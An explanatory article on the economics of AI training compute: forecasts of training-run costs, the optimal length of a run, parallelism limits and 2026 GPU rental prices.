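Longer training runs raise compute per dollar only when cost means the cluster's purchase price, because amortised cost rises with every extra hour. Training times have grown 1.2-fold a year. Measured by purchase price, compute per dollar grew at least 1.6-fold a year (4-fold growth in compute divided by 2.5-fold growth in cost). Dividing out the longer runs leaves about 1.33-fold, which better chips alone can explain. If compute grew 5-fold, the remainder is 1.67-fold, which is more than chips can explain. Better utilisation and uncertainty in the estimates probably account for most of the gap, and a forecaster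 should not expect compute per dollar to double every year.

### Waiting with a growing budget

Let the budget grow by a factor b each year while price-performance grows by g. The wait for a run that costs C, starting from a budget B, becomes

t = ln(C/B) ÷ ln(g × b)

If compute per dollar grows 1.4-fold a year (g = 1.4), a buyer with a fixed budget equal to a tenth of a run's price can afford it after 6.8 years. If the budget also grows 2.4-fold a year, the compute the buyer can afford grows 3.36-fold a year and the wait falls to 1.9 years. On a logarithmic scale, the growing budget accounts for 72% of that growth and cheaper chips account for the rest.

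| Price of the run relative to today's budget | Fixed budget | Budget growing 2.4-fold a year | Compute growing 4-fold a year, as observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 6.8 years | 1.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 100 times | 13.7 years | 3.8 years | 3.3 years |
| 10,000 times | 27.4 years | 7.6 years | 6.6 years |

The middle column applies to few buyers. A university whose budget grows 3% a year still waits 6.3 years for a tenfold reduction. Even for the richest company, the column applies only for a while, because no budget can grow 2.4-fold a year indefinitely in an economy that grows by a few per cent. Once spending reaches a ceiling, progress slows to roughly the rate in the first column. Several forecasters have tried to estimate when that will happen.

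### Forecasts of when the money would run out

The first of these forecasts started from a trend that OpenAI published in 2018, of compute in the largest runs doubling every three and a half months. In *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, OpenAI argued that this could continue for several more years, noting that the largest runs used hardware worth only single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware.

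Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculated how long anyone could pay for it. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program with the largest run at the time, at about $10 million. Compute was growing tenfold a year, and its price was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years. He concluded that the cost of the largest run would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. It would reach $200 billion, or 1% of US GDP, in five to six years. A company able to spend $20 billion, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, would have to stop after 3.5 to 4.5 years. (Carey combined the two rates slightly wrongly. The correct range is 1.05 to 1.28 years, which brings the government's limit forward by about four to six months.)

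Carey presented these dates as upper bounds, and the trend ended well before them. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* estimates that the compute of the largest run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after about ten doublings in the previous three years. The actual change in prices fell within his wide range, which was equivalent to improvements of 21% to 78% a year. But his ceiling for company spending now looks low. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, though that covers all its work, not just one run.

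Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, repeated the exercise with the same fast trend. At Google's cloud prices, a run on the trend line would have cost over $450 million at the end of 2021, as much as a year of the Apollo programme by October 2024, and more than the entire US GDP by June 2026. Cheaper chips would delay the GDP date only to November 2026 if compute per dollar doubled every four years, and to May 2027 if it doubled every two years.

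They also checked the supply of chips. They estimated, deliberately on the high side, that 35 million AI chips a year went into data centres. By December 2025, a run on the trend line would have needed about 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP, or all of these chips for three years. The largest known run by mid-2025, for xAI's Grok 3, took about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 4,000 times less.

Lohn and Musser correctly concluded that the trend would break within two or three years, and suspected that it already had. They were less accurate about prices. They wrote that Nvidia's A100 offered only 5% more computing per dollar than the V100, but they were comparing 32-bit speeds. At the rental prices they quote, the A100 offered about 2.1 times as much 16-bit computing per dollar. They also expected AI progress to depend much less on larger runs, but the runs kept growing 4-fold or 5-fold a year, down from about 12-fold.

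Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had a more ambitious aim. She wanted to estimate when someone could afford the compute to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world economy profoundly. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, sets out her assumptions about money:

- The price of compute halves every 2.5 years, so a dollar buys 32% more each year.
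- The most expensive run costs $1 billion in 2025.
- Spending then doubles every two years and reaches about $100 billion in 2040, based on what the largest technology companies could raise.
- Spending on a single run never exceeds 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo programme suggested this ceiling.

Cotra's assumption about falling compute prices was good, though prices for recent AI chips have fallen a little faster. Her forecast of a $1 billion run by 2025 was probably about a year early, since the trend of 2.4-fold growth a year gives roughly $460 million for the end of 2025. In 2022 she said that a run of that size by 2025 had become less likely. Her assumption that spending would grow slowly after 2025 already looks doubtful, because OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 is triple that of 2025, but her ceiling on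 spending has not yet been tested.

Cotra also raised her estimate of how much compute a dollar would buy in 2025. Her first version used the V100 at public rental prices and assumed that it ran at a third of its peak speed. In 2022 she assumed a chip two to three times as powerful, running at half its peak speed, and prices two to three times lower for large companies. Together these changes amount to a factor of 6 to 14, or about five to eight years of progress at 1.4-fold a year. Her new figure, 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, was four times the figure from the European Commission's example of an H100 rented at $2 an hour. Even a large customer paying a third of that rent would get slightly less than Cotra's figure in 16-bit arithmetic.

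Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) finds that Cotra's forecasts of spending and the price of compute were close, but that she greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. She expected about 30% a year. The essay puts it at 200%, citing John Crox's 2025 review of a later version of the model, though this is at the high end of published estimates. Even so, a forecaster who is right about prices and budgets can be badly wrong about when a capability becomes affordable if they misjudge algorithmic progress.

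In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, about some of the same quantities. Their median forecast for the most expensive run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, less than GPT-4 cost. Their forecasts for later years imply that spending doubles only every 8.4 years. Hadshar reports that many took current costs and applied "a modest multiplier", and that some teams argued that recent growth could not last.

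Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) shows how much such a date depends on judgement. Extending the growth rate of training costs for all AI systems put a $233 billion run, 1% of US GDP in 2021, in 2032. The author expected growth to slow, so his best guess was 2040, with a 90% range from 2033 to 2062.

| Forecast | Starting cost of the largest run | Growth in cost per year | Result |
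|---|---|---|---|
| Carey | $10 million in 2018 | 5-fold to 8-fold | $200 billion by 2023 or 2024 |
| Cotra's 2020 report | $1 billion in 2025 | 1.4-fold | about $100 billion in 2040 |
| Lohn and Musser, constant prices | $450 million in 2021 | 12-fold | $450 billion in 2024 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | $35 million in 2024 | 1.1-fold | about $300 million in 2050 |
| Epoch AI, best guess in 2023 | $380 million in 2025 | 1.6-fold | $233 billion in 2040 |
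| Trend measured since 2016 | $40 million in 2023 | 2.4-fold | $233 billion in 2033 |

The last row extrapolates from the amortised cost of GPT-4. Extrapolating instead from the purchase price of its machines, $800 million, at 2.5-fold growth a year gives $233 billion in 2029. Most of the forecasters disagreed far more about how fast spending would grow than about the price of chips. The two forecasts that followed the 2018 trend were too high, and those that expected growth to slow soon have so far been too low.

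### The price of two years

A government could skip part of the wait by spending more at once. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, estimated what the United States could train by the end of 2027 if it pooled the country's AI resources and spent the same share of GDP as on Apollo. They were not predicting or recommending such a project. Their calculation has four steps:

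1. **Money.** At its peak, NASA received about 0.8% of US GDP, equivalent to $244 billion a year today. The project spends that for three years. A fifth goes on things other than hardware, which leaves $195 billion a year.
2. **Chips.** A dollar spent on H100s buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, and this improves by 30% a year. Three years of purchases therefore buy 1 + 1.3 + 1.69 = 3.99 times what the first year buys, or about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP/s.
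3. **Precision.** Training in 8-bit arithmetic doubles the speed to 3.4 × 10²² FLOP/s.
4. **Time.** The run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40% utilisation. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

Berg and Ho describe this as about 10,000 times GPT-4, but dividing by their own figure for GPT-4, 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, gives about 5,700. The larger ratio fits the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in their introduction. Their second estimate, based on Nvidia's sales, suggested that the project could gather chips equal to 27 million H100s. They put the resulting run at 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, but it comes to 1.8 × 10²⁹ with the utilisation, precision and duration used in the first calculation.

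If the largest run grew 4-fold a year from GPT-4, it would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in late 2029; at 5-fold growth, it would get there in late 2028. The project would therefore be one to two years ahead of the trend; Berg and Ho say about two. They think that putting existing chips under one organisation would gain about a year, because the largest project would have four to five times as much compute, though everyone else would lose their chips.

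The hardware in the first calculation costs about $586 billion. If price-performance grows 30% a year, the same purchases made two years later would cost $347 billion, so buying two years earlier adds about $240 billion. The government would still own the machines after the run. By the amortised method, 100 days of training would use up only about $33 billion of their value.

The historical comparison is inexact. Lohn and Musser put Apollo at 2.2% of GDP a year, but Carey's figures put NASA's peak budget at 0.55% of US GDP ($4.5 billion of $815 billion in 1966). Carey also gives 1% for the Manhattan Project, but his source compares three years of spending with a single year's GDP. Berg and Ho give 0.4% for its peak year. Using 0.55% for Apollo would cut the project's run by about a third, to 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is only three months' difference on a trend of 4-fold growth a year.

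### Whether the chips, power and money exist

World chip sales have grown enough to make the project's order look possible. According to Epoch AI's sales data, buyers spent $60.1 billion in the last quarter of 2025 on AI chips with about the same performance as 5.4 million H100s. At that rate, the world buys the equivalent of 27 million H100s in five quarters. But buyers were already spending at a rate of $240 billion a year, so a government's order would roughly double the market and push up prices. Berg and Ho don't account for this price increase, but they do warn that a war over Taiwan, which might be the reason for starting the project, could cut off the supply of chips.

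Berg and Ho estimate that the machines would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption of 5.7. Cottier and colleagues extrapolated from past models and expected AI supercomputers to need about a gigawatt by 2029. Power stations of more than 3 gigawatts have typically taken about five years to build. Berg and Ho think the government could move faster, because companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027. The government could also use emergency powers to put its orders first or to take power from nearby plants.

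The estimate of 7.4 gigawatts may be too low. The assumptions behind it include 40% utilisation, but a chip waiting for data still draws a lot of power. If Berg and Ho reduced the power in proportion to utilisation, the machines could need up to 18.5 gigawatts, and the planned gas plants would not be enough.

Even so, companies are planning on a similar scale. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2025 and forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027. OpenAI will spread this capacity over many sites and use much of it to serve customers, so it could not put it all into one run.

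Money is no longer the obstacle it was when Carey and Cotra wrote. Meta plans $145 billion of capital spending for 2026, about 60% of the project's yearly budget, so two companies spending that much would exceed it. But such companies also pay for buildings, and their chips have to train many models and run them for users. The largest single run is therefore much smaller than these budgets could support. To complete a run that large by 2027, the project would need the companies to give up most of their other work.

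Some of the work also has to happen in order. Developers test a new design in a series of larger and larger runs before they risk the full budget, and Berg and Ho suggest that this is partly why GPT-4.5, OpenAI's successor to GPT-4, took longer to train than expected. A project that increased training compute several hundredfold in under three years would have to shorten that series or skip parts of it, and could lose hundreds of billions of dollars if the final run failed.

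## Long computations: starting now, waiting, or buying more machines

Someone who can already afford a computation that takes years may still finish it sooner by waiting to buy the machine, because a later machine can be fast enough to overtake one that started today. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) works out how long the job has to be for waiting to help. The paper is partly a joke, but its algebra is sound.

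### When waiting pays

Suppose a buyer with a fixed budget buys one machine and keeps it until the job is done. The job would take N months on a machine bought today, and the speed that the budget buys doubles every 18 months. After a wait of s months, the new machine is 2^(s/18) times as fast, so the buyer finishes after

s + N × 2^(−s/18) months

Each month of waiting adds a month to the first term and takes something off the second. The saving is largest at the start, when a month's wait shortens the computation by N × ln(2) ÷ 18 months. Waiting therefore pays only if that is more than one month, which means

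N > 18 ÷ ln(2) ≈ 26 months

For a longer job, setting the derivative to zero gives the best wait:

best wait = 26 × ln(N ÷ 26) months

After the best wait, the computation itself always takes 26 months, however long it would have taken on the old machine.

Gottbrath and colleagues give the example of a job that takes 41.2 months. The best wait is 12 months, by which time the same money buys a machine 1.59 times as fast. That machine needs 26 months, so the buyer finishes after 38 months and saves a little over three. Waiting too long wastes the gain. With a 40-month job, a buyer who waits two years and then computes for 16 months finishes no earlier than one who started at once. (The paper credits a ten-month wait with a gain of five months on that job, but its own formula gives 2.8, which is the most that any wait can save.)

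N depends on the budget as well as the job. If the job divides cleanly between machines, a buyer with twice the money can buy two machines and halve N, so a rich enough buyer never has to wait.

At other rates of progress, the threshold is 1 ÷ ln(g) years, where g is the yearly growth factor of price-performance. Doubling every 18 months means growth of 59% a year, faster than any of the rates for AI chips. The table gives the threshold for those rates.

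| Yearly growth in price-performance | Shortest job worth delaying | Best wait for a five-year job | Time saved on that job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59%, as in 1999 | 26 months | 22 months | 12 months |
| 49% | 30 months | 21 months | 9 months |
| 41% | 35 months | 19 months | 6 months |
| 30% | 46 months | 12 months | 2 months |
| 8%, limited by memory bandwidth | 13 years | none | none |

If compute per dollar improves by 41% a year, waiting six months, the best choice, would finish the 41-month job from 1999 only about two weeks sooner. That assumes smooth progress, but a buyer who waits six months may find the same chips still on sale. In a year when prices rise, as GPU rental prices did in 2026, waiting brings no gain.

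### The longest training run worth starting

*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar argument to AI. It fixes the finishing date and looks for the start date that gets the most computing out of a given budget, whereas the earlier argument fixed the amount of work and looked for the earliest finish. Starting later gets the developer better chips but leaves less time to run them. If price-performance grows at a continuous rate r, which equals ln(g), the best length for the run is 1 ÷ r years, the same threshold as before. A developer who trains for longer than that will get less computing than a rival with the same budget who starts later and finishes on the same day.

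Better chips, better training methods and growing budgets are all reasons to start a training run later. The limit on the run's length is one divided by the sum of the three growth rates.

| What improves during the wait | Sum of the yearly rates | Longest run |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.28 | 3.55 years |
| Chips and software | 0.82 | 1.22 years |
| Chips and budgets | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Chips, software and budgets | 1.85 | 6.5 months |

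The last figure was 2.5 months in the article's original version. Epoch AI corrected it in June 2023, but the old number still appears in the conclusion.

Growing budgets shorten the limit only if the developer has to buy all the chips at the start. A developer who can add chips during the run has no reason to delay it until the budget grows, so the limit for chips and budgets goes back up to 3.55 years. In May 2026 Epoch AI added a calculation that combines adding chips during the run with software progress, which gives a limit of 10.2 months. This is shorter than the 1.22 years for chips and software alone because chips added later still have to use the methods chosen at the start.

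A later update by Epoch AI leaves out budgets because it assumes that developers can add chips. With hardware improving 1.35-fold a year and methods 3-fold, it puts the limit at 8.6 months (90% confidence interval 6.1 to 14.2). This result depends mostly on the rate for methods, which is the less certain of the two. If methods improve 1.6-fold to 2.2-fold a year, which fits the evidence for models of GPT-2's size, the same formula gives 11 to 16 months.

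### How long developers actually train

The formula describes a choice that developers seldom face. New generations of chips appear every year or two, and most training runs last a few months, so delaying a run usually doesn't get the developer a better chip. The formula also counts the full price of the chips against one run, though the developer keeps them for later runs. But Sevilla and colleagues accept that a renter who needs only a small share of the market's chips should wait until just before the deadline and then rent a very large number for a short time.

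Past runs don't look like the result of this kind of planning either. In 95 runs of known length up to early 2023, the chips were on average about two and a half years old and offered roughly half the speed per dollar of the best chips on sale. Longer runs also got more computing per dollar, which suggests that many developers could have gained by training for longer. The longest run took six months, so the data fit every version of the limit except the shortest.

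Jaime Sevilla has since said that developers mostly weigh the improvement from further training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. He still expects a limit of around a year to hold as long as chips and methods improve this quickly. That seems right, but it means the formula gives only an upper limit on the length of a run and doesn't explain the length developers choose.

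A developer can partly get around the ceiling by moving a half-trained model to new chips and new methods. OpenAI kept changing the design of its program for the video game Dota 2 while training it, but a new version trained from scratch with the final design needed only about 20% as much training.

According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, training runs rarely last more than six months, because the model could be out of date on release. Llama 3.1 405B took about two months and GPT-4 between 90 and 100 days. But Epoch AI finds that training time has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020 for language models that were among the five largest at release. (Estimates for other groups of models are 1.2-fold to 1.3-fold.) At that rate, the longest runs would reach 8.6 months in about May 2027, with a 90% range from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs have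 supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Once runs stop getting longer, developers who want to maintain that growth will have to use more chips at once.

### Buying the earlier date with more chips

A buyer who wants a result a year earlier also needs to run more chips at once. If chip performance grows 41% a year and chip prices stay constant, the buyer needs 1.41 times as many of last year's chips. Adding chips works for a job that divides as well as the DES search, but most computations include steps that must run in sequence.

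Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's each month. These runs would happen side by side, so it doesn't follow that the site could finish a single run in 1.3 days.

Amdahl's law gives the time for a job that is only partly divisible:

time = hours of sequential steps + (hours of divisible work ÷ number of chips)

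*Scalability Analysis of Distributed Kolmogorov-Arnold Network Training on High-Performance Computing Systems* (2026) reports that training an unusual kind of neural network was 5.99 times as fast on eight GPUs as on one. That speedup is consistent with about 4.9% of the work being sequential. The table applies this share to a job that takes 100 hours on one chip.

| Chips | Hours to finish | Chip-hours to pay for |
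|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 52.5 | 105 |
| 8 | 16.8 | 134 |
| 32 | 7.9 | 252 |
| 128 | 5.6 | 722 |
| Unlimited | 4.9 | Unlimited |

Suppose a buyer who can do this job in 7.9 hours with 32 chips had wanted to do it just as fast a year earlier. Chips from that year take 1.41 times as long on every step, so the sequential steps alone take 6.9 hours. That leaves one hour for the rest, which needs about 140 chips. The job therefore costs more than four times as much, instead of the 1.41 times it would cost if all the work could be split among chips. About 17 months back, the sequential steps take the full 7.9 hours, and adding chips can't get the job done in time. Before that, the buyer has to accept a slower result, whatever the budget.

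This is the severe case, in which the sequential steps are calculations that speed up with each new chip. If the steps are mostly waiting for messages between chips, an older machine is not much worse, because those delays have improved more slowly than any other feature of the hardware. If the delays had not improved at all, 45 of the older chips would be enough for the date a year earlier.

### Communication between chips

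Chips that share a job also have to exchange results, which takes longer when there are more chips. *The Life of a Token* (2026) reports that seven GPUs trained a model only 4.69 times as fast as one, even though each of the seven had as much work as the single GPU. Communication took up about 15% of each step with two GPUs and 24% with seven.

Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues measured this on much larger clusters in *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (2024). When they kept the amount of work per step fixed and went from 16 H100s to 256, utilisation fell from 40% to below 15%, so 16 times as many chips gave less than 6 times the speed. Keeping the amount of work per chip constant helped, but going from 128 GPUs to 2,048 still cut the speed per chip by 37%, while each chip drew only 6% less power. Better ways of dividing the work recovered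 part of the loss, and one of them raised the speed at 2,048 GPUs by 53%.

In the same experiments, an A100 reached 60% utilisation on a task where the H100 reached 41%, because arithmetic had sped up far more than the links between chips. The H100's peak speed is 3.2 times the A100's, but at those utilisations a buyer who has to use the older chips could replace each H100 with 2.2 A100s.

### The largest run that divides efficiently

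Training a language model involves two kinds of sequence. The text passes through the model's layers in order, forwards and then backwards, and the program then adjusts the parameters before it starts on the next batch of text. Developers can split the work in several ways, each of which needs its own kind of communication:

- Each chip, or group of chips, takes part of the batch. They have to combine their results once per batch.
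- Each chip takes some of the layers and passes its results on. Chips wait idle at the beginning and end of a batch unless the program cuts the batch into small pieces and feeds them through one after another. With 8 groups of layers and 8 pieces, a simple schedule leaves the chips idle 47% of the time; with 64 pieces, 10%.
- Several chips share the multiplication of a single large matrix. They have to exchange results after every one or two multiplications, so they need very fast links.

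In models with separate "expert" parts, different experts can also run on different chips. Large runs combine these methods. The run for Falcon-180B, a language model with 180 billion parameters, split the batch 64 ways, the layers 8 ways and the matrices 8 ways, for a total of 4,096 GPUs.

*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) models how far a three-month training run can be split across more chips. On H100s, utilisation begins to fall seriously at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because each chip's share of the work becomes so small that the chip spends too much time moving data. Beyond that point, adding chips still speeds up the run, but speed grows only as roughly the two-thirds or three-quarters power of the number of chips. To halve the time, a developer then needs 2.5 to 2.8 times as many chips and pays for 26% to 41% more chip-hours.

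Extra chips stop helping altogether at about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, according to a simple calculation by Epoch AI. A model with 120 layers needs about 480 matrix multiplications in a row for each batch. If each takes at least 9 microseconds, including communication, a batch takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, so at most about 1.8 billion batches fit into three months. At 4 million tokens per batch, that is 7.3 × 10¹⁵ tokens, enough to train a model with roughly 400 trillion parameters by the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens, and then by six, gives the limit in FLOP.

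Both limits shrink with the square of the time available, so a run half as long can be only a quarter as large. By this rule, a run the size of GPT-4's would start to lose efficiency on H100s if it had to finish in less than about three days. The threshold is about two weeks for Grok 4, the largest run that Epoch AI knows of, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

A three-month training run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would be 40 times the size of Grok 4's. At 4-fold to 5-fold growth a year, training runs would reach that size two to three years after Grok 4. The government project that Berg and Ho describe would be six to ten times that size. Their assumption of 40% utilisation therefore looks optimistic unless the project had better links between its chips or could use much larger batches.

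Larger batches are the most promising way past the limits because they reduce the number of sequential steps. But beyond a certain size, adding text to a batch hardly improves each adjustment of the parameters, and nobody outside the leading laboratories knows how quickly that size grows with the model. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume it grows slowly, which means training starts to lose efficiency at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Under a more optimistic published estimate, this happens at 3 × 10³³ FLOP. They expect better links to raise the limits by a factor of 100 at most. Cost may be the first limit reached, since 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at the rental prices of September 2024.

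These limits would hardly have mattered for existing models. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a three-month training run on V100s could efficiently use up to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than 100 times GPT-4's training compute. At 30% utilisation, about 68,000 V100s could have trained GPT-4 in 95 days. With servers and networking, they would have cost about $1.6 billion, twice the price of the machines OpenAI used. On Jones's figures, that order would have exceeded Nvidia's data-centre sales for a quarter of 2020, so the buyer would probably have had trouble getting enough chips before having trouble dividing the work among them.

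## Renting GPUs in 2026: a year in which prices rose

In 2026 customers had trouble getting enough chips even for ordinary jobs, and rents went up. Silicon Data, which publishes daily GPU rental prices, put the H100 at just under $2 an hour in January and nearly $3 in early August, according to *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升*, an article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. The rule of falling prices therefore did not hold for renters during this period.

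Before that, H100 rents had fallen for two years, following the rule. *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the price range for the middle half of one-year contracts. That range fell from $2.65–$3.30 an hour in late 2023 to $1.45–$1.95 in October 2025. At the midpoints, a dollar bought about 32% more H100 time each year, close to the slow rate for AI chips. By April 2026 the range had risen to $2.10–$2.70, about the same as in mid-2024.

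The table shows rental prices for three chips through 2026. Many of the figures come from Ornn. According to Chowdhry (2026), in *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*, the company arranges short-term rentals and builds its index only from completed transactions. The June price is from FutureSearch's *January 2027*, and Ornn's August and September prices are from the Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*.

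| Date in 2026 | Index | H100 | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Silicon Data | just under $2 | | just under $5 |
| Mid-June | Ornn | | $3.47–3.78 | |
| Early August | Silicon Data | nearly $3 | | $5.50–5.80 |
| Early August | Ornn | $2.69 | | |
| 7 September | Ornn | $3.28 | $4.56 | $6.75 |
| 16 October | unnamed, completed rentals | $2.74 | | |
| 28 November | unnamed | $2.95 | $6.88 | $9.52 |

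The last row comes from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Its figures may also be from Ornn's index, since Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* gives Ornn's H200 price at about that time as $6.53. Even the A100, which Nvidia announced in 2020, cost 20% more to rent on 1 September than on 1 March, according to Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (2026).

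### Why the measures disagree

On 16 October an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour. The median of 36 advertised rates, collected from 34 providers in the same week, was 29% higher, at $3.53. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) warns against comparing the two directly. The index covers only specialist GPU clouds and gives large rentals more weight, while the median counts a small provider's listing as much as a big one's.

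Asking prices also move less often. SemiAnalysis explains in *The Great GPU Shortage* that providers set a fixed price for on-demand chips, which customers can rent without a commitment, and change it only when too many chips are idle or all of them are taken. Most of the money goes to contracts of three months or longer, with privately negotiated prices. In January 2026 a one-year H100 contract cost $1.50 to $2.05 an hour, while on-demand rates were $2.20 to $3.00. The $3 that Karpathy used for his GPT-2 run that month was therefore an ordinary on-demand price.

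The choice of provider affects the price even more. An unofficial guide to Silicon Data's prices, *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, puts the H100 at about $2.60 from specialist clouds and $7.40 from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which seldom change their rates. SemiAnalysis' composite index, which gives the largest clouds extra weight, hardly moved between January ($2.82) and March ($2.80). Over the same two months, the midpoint of the firm's price range for one-year contracts rose by about a third.

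Ornn's index moved differently from the others. Its H100 and B200 prices fell to about 23% below their January level during the first quarter, according to a Russian article, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia*. Tunguz reports that Ornn's B200 price then went from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 in late April, so the rise is much larger when measured from March than from January. In May, Ornn's H100 price jumped to about $3.20 and fell back to $2.63, while Silicon Data's rose gradually to $2.64.

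The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose crypto fund has invested in Ornn, published a comparison of Ornn's prices in January and late October. News reports differ on how much the H100's price rose. Asianet Newsable gives 35%, while the Russian article gives 54%. All these sources report autumn prices well above those in January.

### The price of 100,000 H100-hours

At 50% utilisation, an H100 performs 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP in 100,000 hours, a little over half of GPT-3's training compute. In January those hours cost about $200,000 at Silicon Data's price. In mid-October they cost $274,000 according to the index of completed rentals, or 37% more.

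Advertised rates give almost the same increase. The midpoint of SemiAnalysis' on-demand range for January is $2.60, so the job would have cost $260,000 then and $353,000 in October, or 36% more. Comparing the $200,000 with the $353,000 would exaggerate the rise to 77%. (Each pair combines two different surveys, so the close agreement is partly luck.)

In January, a forecaster using the middle rate for AI chips, 41% a year, would have expected the job to cost about $155,000 in October. A customer with $150,000 would have planned to wait ten months. By late November the job cost $295,000, almost twice the customer's budget. Applying the rule backwards from October gives $354,000 for January, when the job actually cost less. In the formula, g was about 0.66 a year.

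### Moving to a newer chip

The rule assumes that buyers switch to better chips as they come out, so the fairest test is to price the same work on a B200. A B200 is at most about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, so the job takes at least 40,000 B200-hours at equal utilisation.

| Date in 2026 | On H100s | On B200s |
|---|---|---|
| January | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Early August, Silicon Data | $300,000 | $220,000–232,000 |
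| 7 September, Ornn | $328,000 | $270,000 |
| 28 November | $295,000 | $381,000 |

A customer who moved to the B200 in August saved about a quarter compared with staying on the H100, but still paid 10% to 16% more than in January. By late November the B200 was the more expensive choice for this kind of work. The comparison with January is worse on Ornn's figures, which imply a B200 price that month of only about $3 an hour, or $120,000 for the job.

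Lower precision would not have helped either. Using 4-bit arithmetic makes the B200 a better deal, but that was also true in January, when a B200-hour cost much less. Rents rose on every chip that customers could already get in January, so only newer chips or better software could have saved them money.

Software did make finished models cheaper to run. SemiAnalysis reports that Blackwell chips can now produce 30 times as many tokens per second on demanding work as the H100 generation did a year earlier. Even at five times the rent, each token would cost a sixth as much. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in November that token prices had dropped almost 60% since May, according to IT之家's *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨*. Tokens became cheaper even though an hour of computing became more expensive, much as better methods lowered the cost of GPT-2 faster than chips did.

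Ornn's paper compares chips using rents from 1 September. A million tokens from the language model Llama 2 70B cost $0.26 on a fully occupied H100 and $0.16 on a fully occupied B200. That 38% saving roughly cancels the rise in H100 rents since January. For another model, gpt-oss-120b, the older A100 was cheapest, at $0.12 per million tokens, though Ornn took the A100 and H100 speeds from tests with different software.

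### Why rents rose

Most explanations for the price rise start with AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps and call a language model at each one. SemiAnalysis points to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and to Anthropic's annualised revenue, which rose from $9 billion to over $25 billion in one quarter. By March, customers had booked all the GPU capacity due to come online before August or September.

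Vlad Galabov, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, made a similar case in April. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026) quotes him as saying that demand rose from 6 million tokens a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion in March. The first number is probably an error for 6 billion, because a 2,500-fold rise in five months is not believable. Galabov also said that OpenAI had cut back its video generator, Sora, to free chips for other services.

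The best evidence for growing demand is Ornn's data on the A100. Between March and September, the capacity that providers listed grew by 13%, and the share rented rose from 74% to 90%. Customers were renting about 37% more A100 capacity at a 20% higher price. If a shrinking supply had caused the price rise, they would have rented less. The data don't show what customers were doing with the capacity, and Ornn says it has not established a cause.

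Shortages of parts limited how fast new supply could arrive. The best-documented shortage is of memory. SemiAnalysis found that contract prices for two common kinds were on course to reach four and five times their year-earlier levels in the first quarter of 2026. Server makers then raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the memory, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters. SemiAnalysis also lists two other bottlenecks, TSMC's most advanced production lines and high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor in an AI chip. Galabov adds power and grid connections, but the article gives no figures for how much capacity they delayed.

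Long contracts left few chips for other renters. AI laboratories took large clusters for four or five years and renewed their leases on H100s and H200s instead of returning them. *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 华尔街见闻, reports SemiAnalysis's finding that so few chips were left for leases under three years that this market almost stopped trading and its prices became badly distorted. Some of the rise in prices therefore reflects short-term renters competing in a small part of the market.

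### Rent and the cost of owning a chip

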